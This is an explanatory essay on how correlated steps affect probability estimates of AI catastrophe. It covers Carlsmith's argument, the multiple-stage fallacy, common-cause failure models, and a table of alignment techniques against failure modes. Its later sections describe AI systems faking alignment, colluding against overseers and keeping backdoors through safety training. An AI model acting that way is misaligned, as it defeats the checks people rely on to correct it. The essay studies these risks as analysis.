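# Shared Causes, Direct Links and Selection Effects between the Steps of AI Risk Arguments

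## How arguments for AI catastrophe are split into steps, and why the steps can be correlated

Researchers who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe often present the argument as a series of steps. Each step, or premise, is a claim that must be true for that argument to reach its conclusion. One step might be that companies will build a certain kind of AI system, and another that those systems will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, here including power over people. The analyst gives each step a probability and multiplies these to estimate the joint probability, the chance that all the steps hold.

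The steps in these arguments are rarely independent. Two steps are dependent, or correlated, when learning about one changes the probability of the other. Suppose the first powerful AI systems turn out to be misaligned. Their developers may have been careless, in which case they probably built weak safeguards too. Or the misaligned systems may have damaged the safeguards. Or the analyst may have looked only at disasters, where misalignment and weak safeguards appear together because neither alone would have made the news. The correlation can be the same size in all three cases, but the remedy differs, and the right estimate sometimes does too.

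### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains one of the most closely argued chains. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

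| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
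| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. When he put low and high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements from 2021 and 2022, included here to show how he reached them.

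His reasons show how much each step depends on the earlier ones. The 40% for step 3 reflects a worry that machine learning developers select systems for good measured behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, but he also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. For step 5, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the end of human control. But he also thought that a world that had already let that much damage happen would be in serious trouble.

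Other writers divide the argument into different steps. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, identified three explicit premises in the book: that such an AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something whose side effects would destroy humanity, and that all existing plans for preventing this will fail. The reviewer added two more premises that the book takes for granted. A writer in Lawfare reduced the same book to three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. There is no standard list, and analysts choose how many steps to use.

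### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The middle column of Carlsmith's table holds conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B once one learns that A holds. The standard definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the chain rule:

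P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

The same pattern holds for longer chains, with each step's probability conditioned on all the earlier steps. With three steps, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). Multiplying P(A) by P(B) gives the right probability for A and B together only when the two are independent, because only then does P(B|A) equal P(B).

The chain rule is a rearrangement of the definition of conditional probability, so it always holds. If the conditional probabilities are right, the product is the right joint probability, whether the dependence comes from careless developers, sabotaged safeguards or a skewed sample. An analyst who has the correct P(B|A) and then raises the product "to allow for correlation" counts the correlation twice.

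The probability of a step depends on which other steps are assumed to hold. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, leaving out the one about strong incentives, and lowered his probability that safe systems would be difficult to build from 40% to 35%. He explained that without strong incentives, fewer unsafe systems would look attractive to deploy. If the probability of strong incentives is 80%, his figures imply that the difficulty step has about a 15% chance of holding when incentives are weak, since 0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15. Using 35% in the six-step version would be wrong, because that version estimates the difficulty step on the assumption that incentives are strong.

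That kind of mistake, using a figure that ignores the earlier steps, is fairly easy to avoid. Estimating step 5 properly is harder, because an analyst must imagine having watched steps 1 to 4 come true and having learned from them how good the developers are, how governments react and how the technology works. Carlsmith warned that people may not manage this, and may therefore treat the steps as less correlated than they are.

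### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky named these errors the multiple-stage fallacy, which is to split an event into many stages, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a number that is far too small. His example was an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to a little under 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Two more stages at 50% each would give him a 25% chance, but traders on prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably pictured the weak candidate of 2015 in the later stages, rather than a candidate who had already won four times.

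Besides this failure to update, Yudkowsky listed two further faults. People forget that there may be other routes to the outcome that don't require every listed stage. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so adding stages pushes the product towards zero whatever the subject. The dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with a claim whose correct probability is 0.9, split into 24 parts. An analyst who treats the parts as independent and gives each a confident-sounding 0.95 ends up at about 0.29. To get back to 0.9, the analyst would have to give each part about 0.996, which most people would be embarrassed to write down.

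Ignoring earlier steps when estimating later ones makes the product of the probabilities too small only when the earlier steps make the later ones more likely, as in all of Yudkowsky's examples. The product is too large when an earlier step makes a later one less likely, for instance because visible misbehaviour puts people on their guard.

The label has drawn a good deal of irritation. One reader answered the dialogue by coining the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule of probability is false. The same reader agreed that Yudkowsky had identified a real problem, but attributed it to treating optional stages as required and to conditioning badly, neither of which follows from having many stages. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that some events really do need many conditions, and that an argument with only one or two premises can hide this.

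*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) gives the fullest defence of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Kaufman had estimated in a blog post whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky had held up the estimate as a bad example, calling it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that all his figures were conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had said so in a footnote. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that added much. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine really having seen the earlier steps happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Still, he thought the method was good in general. Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy by multiplying the rates at each stage, and in his experience this works much better than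 guessing the total.

Kaufman also rightly observed that two examples are not much of a test. Trump's nomination is a single event, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. The case does show fairly clearly how large an update people can miss, in this instance from 25% to 74% over two stages.

A comment on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay comes closer to the real difficulty. The commenter wrote that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a simple explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, in which case almost every later step would also be more likely to succeed, including the development of revival technology. The analyst has to find that explanation before changing any of the later numbers, which is hard to do with about 30 of them. A stage-by-stage estimate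 can easily miss a factor that affects many steps, even when its author is trying to condition each step on the earlier ones.

### A dispute over 2.6%

The same quarrel resumed in 2026, this time directly about AI. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The estimate rests on five ways in which disaster might fail to happen. There was a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, there was a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and failing that a 70% chance that better methods do. Failing that, there was a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the technology down, and lastly a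 20% chance that the AI simply could not defeat humanity. The chance that all five protections fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026,

so the arithmetic is correct. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since each number was explicitly conditional on the failure of the earlier protections. He added that people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply at all.

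Harms granted that the estimate avoided the most obvious errors, but argued that people can say they have conditioned without having done so. The review had referred to taking "the outside view on each step", which means falling back on a general sense of uncertainty at every stage. Harms illustrated the problem with a deliberately silly example in which humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. If 99% feels like a modest figure for any given year and is used for each one, the chance of surviving all hundred is about 37%. Disaster is then 63% likely, solely because of the decision to count in years.

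The estimate looks weakest in its two 70% figures. Better methods are needed only if ordinary training has failed, and that failure is evidence that alignment is hard. This should lower the second figure, the chance that better methods work. The 70% may already include that reduction, because researchers trying deliberately should do better than training by default, and the two effects could cancel. But we can't tell from the numbers how large the reduction was. If the chance that better methods fail were 60% instead of 30%, the total would double to 5.2%.

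Harms also applied the method to the hopeful steps. For a near miss to prevent catastrophe, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had himself noted that five steps at 80% each give a total probability of about one in three. A commenter on the post objected that this gets the logic backwards, because if doom requires many things to go wrong, preventing any one of them is enough for safety. The objection is right about the list as a whole, but Harms's point was that a single item on the list can itself depend on several steps all succeeding.

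If the conditional probabilities are correct, it makes no difference whether you estimate the chance of doom or the chance of escape, since the two must add up to 1. Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting his argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine. He got about 95%, consistent with his 5% for doom. He did not think the exercise removed much bias, because by then he was used to his six premises.

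Harms listed several routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse, to which Bentham's Bulldog had separately given 8%, and a gradual process in which people lose out to AI without any single failure. Carlsmith had described his own figure as a lower bound for the same reason, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit. The probability of omitted routes has to be added to the total, and adjusting for correlation among the listed steps does not do this.

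### A two-step example

Two steps are enough to show how dependence works. Let A be "the first widely deployed advanced AI systems are misaligned", and let B be "the safeguards around them are too weak to stop a misaligned system". In an invented set of 100 comparable cases where a society deploys advanced AI, A holds in 50 and B holds in 50, so P(A) = P(B) = 0.5. Both hold in 34.

| | B: safeguards too weak | Not B: safeguards strong enough | Total |
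|---|---|---|---|
| A: systems misaligned | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Not A: systems not misaligned | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An analyst who multiplies the unconditional probabilities gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which would be right if A and B were independent. The true joint probability is 0.34, so this understates the risk by about a quarter. The conditional probabilities can be calculated from the rows: P(B|A) is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68, and P(B|not A) is 0.16 / 0.50 = 0.32. The safeguards are therefore more than twice as likely to be too weak if the systems are misaligned than if they are not. The chain rule then gives the correct joint probability, 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

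The table is symmetrical, so P(A|B) is also 0.68, and misalignment and weak safeguards are equally good evidence for each other. We can't tell from the table whether one influences the other or, if so, which.

### Where a correlation can come from

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes it as follows. If two events occur together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or some earlier factor causes both. In the simplest case that factor also screens off the two events from each other, so once its value is known, learning about one event gives no further information about the other.

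In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3%. The bad food explains all of this correlation, because once we know whether the food was bad, the leading man's illness doesn't make the leading lady's any more likely.

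The principle has exceptions, and one that matters for arguments in steps is that it does not cover events that overlap. If a dart lands in a small circle drawn inside a larger one, it has also landed in the larger one. The two events are correlated because they overlap, so no causal explanation is needed. Carlsmith's steps 4 and 5 are partly like this. Step 5 concerns the growth of the power-seeking described in step 4, so it cannot hold unless step 4 does. Before looking for a cause behind a correlation, an analyst should check whether the two steps are partly the same claim.

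Philosophers and statisticians draw causal claims as diagrams, with an arrow from X to Y when X has a direct influence on Y. The correlation between A and B can then come from three sources:

- **Shared cause** (A ← C → B): some factor C, such as careless developers, influences both A and B, so that they tend to hold or fail together.
- **Direct link** (A → B, or B → A): one step influences the other, as when misaligned systems damage the safeguards around them.
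- **Selection effect** (A → S ← B): A and B both influence S, whether a case comes to the analyst's attention, and looking only at the cases that do creates a correlation or distorts one.

Reichenbach's own list does not include selection, because his principle concerns how often events occur across all cases, and selection leaves some cases out. More than one source of correlation can affect the same pair of steps.

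### Learning that a step holds and making it hold

The sources of correlation differ most in what happens when somebody changes a step from outside. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, but pushing the mercury down by hand does not bring rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A) for an intervention, an action that makes A hold regardless of its usual causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observing A also provides information about A's causes and their other effects. An intervention overrides those causes, so in the diagram it removes every arrow that points into A and leaves the other arrows in place.

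In the running example, P(B|A) is 0.68 whatever the causal diagram, but P(B|do(A)) depends on the diagram. Suppose a saboteur at a developer of average carefulness makes the first advanced systems misaligned by tampering with their training. If carelessness was the only reason for the correlation, the sabotage is no evidence about the safeguards, so the chance that they are too weak stays at 0.5. The same is true if the only arrow runs from B to A. If the correlation exists only because misaligned systems damage their safeguards, the sabotage raises that chance to 0.68. If the correlation came only from the way an analyst picked the cases, the sabotage doesn't change the safeguards.

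## When one underlying cause makes several steps more likely

Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, and nobody yet knows which. If it is hard, the first widely deployed advanced systems are more likely to be misaligned (step A in the running example). The safeguards around them are also more likely to be too weak (step B), because developers who can't shape or read a system's aims will probably struggle to build tests and monitors that catch bad ones. Both steps become more likely because they share a cause, the difficulty of alignment, even if neither influences the other.

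### The formula

Write d for the state of the cause, here "hard" or "easy". To find the chance that both steps hold, work out that chance in each state, then average the results, weighting each state by its probability. If the cause screens off the two steps, they are independent within each state, and multiplying is correct there:

P(A and B) = Σ P(d) × P(A|d) × P(B|d),

where Σ means adding up the terms for every value of d.

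Say there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and that each step has a probability of 0.8 if it is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. Then

P(A and B) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34.

Each step still has an unconditional probability of 0.5, so multiplying the two gives 0.25. The totals match those in the 100 invented cases used earlier, which we can now split by how difficult alignment is.

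| | Both A and B | Only A | Only B | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Alignment easy | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 50 |
| All cases | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 100 |

The first row shows screening off. Among the 50 hard cases, the systems are misaligned in 40, and the safeguards are too weak in 32 of those, or 80%. The safeguards are also too weak in 8 of the 10 hard cases where the systems are not misaligned, again 80%. So once we know that alignment is hard, misalignment is no further evidence about the safeguards. In the easy cases, the safeguards are too weak 20% of the time whether or not the systems are misaligned, so the correlation appears only when we combine the two rows.

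The difference between 0.34 and 0.25 is the covariance of P(A|d) and P(B|d), which measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together as d changes. In the hard state each is 0.3 above its average of 0.5, and in the easy state each is 0.3 below it. The product of the two deviations is 0.09 in both states, so the covariance is 0.09. In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(P(A|d), P(B|d)).

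This follows from writing P(A|d) as P(A) plus a deviation and P(B|d) as P(B) plus a deviation, then multiplying the two and averaging over d. Each deviation averages to zero, so the result is P(A) × P(B) plus the average product of the deviations, which is the covariance. A cause therefore has to affect both steps to make them correlated. If the difficulty of alignment changed the chance of misalignment but did not affect the safeguards, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the unconditional probabilities would give the right answer.

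The shared cause also explains why P(B|A) is 0.68 in this example. Alignment is hard in 40 of the 50 cases with misaligned systems, so learning that A holds raises the chance that it is hard from 50% to 80%. The chance of B is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

### Longer chains

The error grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose there are six steps, each with the same probabilities as before (0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy). Multiplying the six unconditional probabilities of 50% gives 1.6%. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶, or 13.1%, more than eight times as much.

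| Step | Chance that alignment is hard, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Chance that all steps so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 34% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 76.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 79.1% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 79.8% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% |

By the time three steps have held, alignment is almost certainly hard, and the probability of each later step settles near 0.80, the probability that a step holds when alignment is hard. Someone who still gave the sixth step 50% after the first five had held would be making the mistake that Yudkowsky accused Nate Silver of making about Donald Trump.

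The probability that all six steps hold depends heavily on how strongly the shared cause affects each one. If each step had a probability of 0.6 in the hard state and 0.4 in the easy one, all six would hold with a probability of 2.5%. With 0.95 and 0.05, that probability would be 36.8%. An analyst who looked at any one step alone couldn't detect the difference, because the step's unconditional probability is 50% in every version.

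### Estimating within each scenario, then averaging

Following the formula, the analyst adjusts for a shared cause by naming it, giving each of its states a probability, estimating every step within each state, multiplying those estimates within the state, and then averaging the products across the states. The averaging comes last because averaging each step over the two states first gives 0.5 for each step, and multiplying those averages gives the same wrong answer of 0.25.

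Estimating each step conditional on the underlying cause is often easier than estimating it conditional on all the earlier steps. For example, an analyst can fairly easily estimate how likely weak safeguards are if alignment is hard. To estimate how likely the sixth step is given the first five, the analyst has to infer that alignment is hard and then make the same kind of estimate. The two methods are alternatives, because using both would count the correlation twice.

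The disputed 2.6% estimate is a less tidy example. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make AI safe and, if so, a 30% chance that better methods fail too. To see how much the first failure might raise the second number, suppose an analyst would give each approach a 30% chance of failing before learning anything about the other. Alignment has a 50% chance of being hard, and either approach fails with probability 0.5 if it is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. The failure of ordinary training then raises the chance that alignment is hard to 83%, and the chance that better methods fail to 43%. With the other figures unchanged, the total rises from 2.6% to 3.7%. If neither approach could fail when alignment is easy, and each failed 60% of the time when it is hard, the second number would be 60% and the total would double. These inputs are invented, and Bentham's Bulldog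 may already have allowed for the effect, but the example lets the disagreement focus on how much more likely the two approaches are to fail if alignment is hard.

One cause with two states will rarely explain all the correlation between the steps. Some developers may be careless whether or not alignment is hard, and when it is hard, the careless ones would tend to have both misaligned systems and weak safeguards. The steps would then still be correlated after conditioning on the difficulty of alignment. The analyst can replace P(B|d) in the formula with P(B|A and d), or add carelessness as a second cause, which makes four scenarios. Three causes with two states each make eight. Another cause is probably worth adding only if it greatly changes the probabilities of at least two steps.

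### When a shared cause lowers the joint probability

A shared cause can also push two steps in opposite directions. Developers who know in advance that alignment is hard might spend heavily on safeguards, while developers who think it easy might not bother. Keep the chance of misalignment at 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, but let the chance of weak safeguards be 0.2 if it is hard and 0.8 if it is easy. Each step still has an unconditional probability of 0.5. The joint probability is now

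0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The covariance is −0.09, and multiplying the unconditional probabilities would overstate the risk by more than half. In this example, developers built the safeguards in response to the difficulty of the problem, not to a misaligned system, so the safeguards are just as strong in the hard cases where the systems turn out well.

Allowing for shared causes won't necessarily make an estimate more pessimistic, because one cause may raise the joint probability of some pairs of steps in a long chain and lower that of others. Estimating the probability of each step within each scenario accounts for both effects without any special rule.

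### Bates's survey and the argument about it

The health economist Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), used a method that removes correlation between steps, and the discussion that followed gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 15% and invited arguments for revising that estimate. Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to give a probability for each, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

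The average answers ranged from 57%, for misbehaving AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build AGI. Multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%. Respondents who estimated the whole risk directly gave 23.2% on average.

Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, independently of the other picks, and multiplied the six answers. He took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 to study why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. The simple mean of the synthetic forecasts was about 9.6%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%. Just over half were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. His explanation was that one very low answer makes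 the whole product low, and a very high answer to another step can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

Part of the fall to 1.6% comes from the method of averaging rather than from correlation. When the picks are independent, the simple mean of the products equals the product of the simple means, so uncertainty about each step does not by itself lower the average risk. The averages behind the 18.7% were geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. Most answers were high, so this raised the averages, which is presumably why 18.7% is so far above 9.6%. Taking a geometric mean of the final products then lowered the result, because many of those products were tiny.

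One reader correctly pointed out that 1.6% could not be the overall probability. In Bates's own results, there is a 7.6% chance of a scenario where the risk is above 35%. Those scenarios alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability. When some scenarios are much more dangerous than others, the overall probability is the average of their risks, weighted by how likely each scenario is, as in the shared-cause formula.

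Bates replied that the spread of risks still matters for deciding what to do. He compared it to owning a house in a district where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year and the others about 1%, so an owner who prepares for the average risk has the wrong plan for either kind of house. This is a good reason to find out which scenario we are in, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

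Picking each stage's answer independently raises a separate problem. Another reader imagined two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of six stages 10%, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives each 99%, for a total of about 94%. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should expect a risk of about 47%. But picking each stage's answer at random from the two of them creates forecasters who agree with Aida about some stages and Bjorn about others. The average answer at each stage is 54.5%, and the mean of the products is 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Yet Aida and Bjorn probably disagree about all six stages for a single reason, such as how hard alignment is.

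Bates had anticipated the problem, calling his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". His example was a world where copying a human brain turns out to be the best route to AGI. That could make AGI more likely to be invented and easier to align, since it would start with human values. Catastrophe requires both that AGI is invented and that alignment fails, and this cause makes the first more likely but the second less likely, so ignoring it would make the estimate too high. His critics were mostly worried about general optimism or pessimism, which moves the steps in the same direction, so ignoring it would make the estimate too low. Bates had tried to adapt the method to allow for correlation, and thought the problem solvable but beyond his own skill as a statistician.

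In reply to the objection about Aida and Bjorn, he checked how strongly the survey answers were correlated. He found more correlation than chance would produce, but thought that most of it involved the question about alignment. He also pointed out that the geometric mean had barely changed in a version of the model where he merged some steps, leaving four. That check is weak evidence on this point, because the model still sampled the four remaining answers independently.

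A third reader suggested a better test, multiplying each respondent's own six answers together and comparing the results with the synthetic forecasts. When Bates did this, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the simple mean from about 9.6% to about 17.3%. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable. Bates thought the difference tolerable because everyone's estimates were already uncertain by a factor of about ten, but picking the answers independently had still lowered the simple mean by nearly half.

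In the formula's terms, the test treats each respondent as a scenario. It correctly multiplies the steps within each scenario before averaging across scenarios. But it can't establish that the steps share a cause in the world. People who are gloomy by temperament may give high answers to all six questions, which would make the answers correlated even if the events were not.

### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

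The same arithmetic applies when engineers protect dangerous equipment with backups. A nuclear plant might have two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor. If the pumps fail independently, adding the second makes a total failure far less likely. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe how one shared cause can disable several parts at once and so defeat this protection. They trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975.

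The simplest model is the beta-factor model. It divides the failures of each part into those that come from a shared cause, which disables every part in the group, and those that affect one part alone. The fraction from the shared cause is called β. If each part fails with probability Q, the chance that both of two parts fail is approximately

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If each part fails 1 time in 100 and a tenth of those failures come from the shared cause, then βQ is 0.001 and the squared term is 0.009², or 0.000081. The probability that both parts fail is the sum, 0.00108, or about 1 in 925, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the failures were independent. The shared cause produces over nine-tenths of the joint failures, even though it causes only a tenth of each part's failures.

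This is another case of the shared-cause formula. Here d is a shock that occurs 1 time in 1,000. If it occurs, both parts fail, and if it doesn't, each fails about 0.9% of the time. Finding one part broken raises the chance that the other is broken from 1% to about 11%.

Adding a third identical part would help very little. If failures were independent, it would cut the chance of total failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. In the beta-factor model, it cuts the chance only from about 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000, because the shock disables the third part too. Keeping two parts and halving β would cut it to about 1 in 1,700. Reducing what the parts have in common can therefore help more than adding another backup.

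The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has practical experience of grouping parts that could fail from a shared cause. Its *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* groups parts mainly by their operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Buying from two manufacturers may help less than it seems to, because the designs can still be alike and the same staff will probably maintain both machines. Even clearly different machines can share a weak point. Plants use both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps partly so that one type can work when the other can't, but in 1998 one plant had failures in both. The fault was in the packing, the seal around the pump shaft, which both types used.

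The NRC also found that some of its models could overstate the risk, because they placed the same diesel generators in several overlapping groups and so might count one common cause more than once. Its staff recommended removing the duplicates. They also acknowledged that the models understate the risk by leaving out most common causes that act across different systems of a plant, partly for lack of data. The NRC found no case between 2006 and 2020 of a common cause affecting both types of pump in this way, and its staff advised treating the possibility as an uncertainty instead of giving it its own number.

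When a problem at a plant could have affected every part in a group, the NRC adjusts the probability of common-cause failure for the whole group. In its experience, the increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for much of the problem's seriousness. The same reasoning applies in the six-step example, where each step that held was evidence about a condition affecting all the others.

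Forecasters of AI catastrophe can borrow the structure of these models, but they lack comparable failure records, so any β for AI safeguards is currently a judgement. The model also doesn't cover cascading failure, a direct link in which one part's breakdown damages the next.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

AI developers also rely on layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) asked how many weaknesses those layers share. They began with two extreme cases. If ten techniques each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, that chance is 1 in 10, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

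The beta-factor model covers cases between fully independent failures and fully shared ones. Suppose each of ten techniques fails 1 time in 10, and a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten. The chance of total failure would then be about 1 in 100, so the ten techniques together would offer no more protection than a single technique that fails 1 time in 100.

Dung and Mai chose seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They judged each of the 49 combinations from the published literature and their own reasoning, without running experiments. They described the analysis as highly exploratory.

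The first of the seven conditions is that safety may require a larger sacrifice, usually of performance, than developers will accept. Second, AI may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. Third, systems may start pretending to be aligned early in training. Fourth, several systems may collude against whoever is checking them. Fifth, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave in many unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Sixth, judging whether a task was done well may be about as hard as doing it. Seventh, good behaviour learned in training may carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

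In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai judged the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | Cost of safety | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the system's outputs | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback: another AI rates them, using written principles | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
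| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate: AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering: researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
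| Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. Nearly the same conditions threaten all three. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. A developer who combines all three therefore gains little protection against the conditions they share. One of these is bad generalisation, which threatens every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

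A few entries in Dung and Mai's table are doubtful because they don't match the text. They accept that AIs working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification might deceive or collude, but the table lists neither as a failure mode of the technique. Counting both would raise its failure modes from two to four. They also call capability jumps a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark them as unclear in the table. Neither change would affect the overlap among the three cheap techniques.

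Dung and Mai highlighted debate and representation engineering because together they cover almost all of the conditions, with only bad generalisation clearly defeating both. They called for more research on whether developers can combine the two at reasonable cost. The pairing looks less secure if two conditions occur together. For example, systems might become deceptive early in training while capabilities also jump. Representation engineering is vulnerable to the deception and debate to the jump, so both could fail even though neither condition alone defeats both. The conditions may well share a cause, since several of them probably hold if alignment is hard.

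To turn the table into a joint probability, an analyst would need the chance of each condition and the chance that each technique fails under it. Suppose, for illustration, that bad generalisation has a 20% chance of occurring, and that three techniques each have a 50% chance of failing if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each technique then fails 14% of the time. Multiplying those three chances gives a 0.27% chance that all three fail, while averaging over the two scenarios gives 2.5%, about nine times as much. A "yes" in the table could stand for a chance of failure well below or well above 50%, so the overlaps show where correlation is likely but not how strong it is.

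There is some experimental evidence that standard techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces bad behaviour only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The backdoor could persist through fine-tuning on good examples, human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. The model behaved well whenever the trigger was absent, and this alone is enough to explain why all three techniques failed to remove the backdoor.

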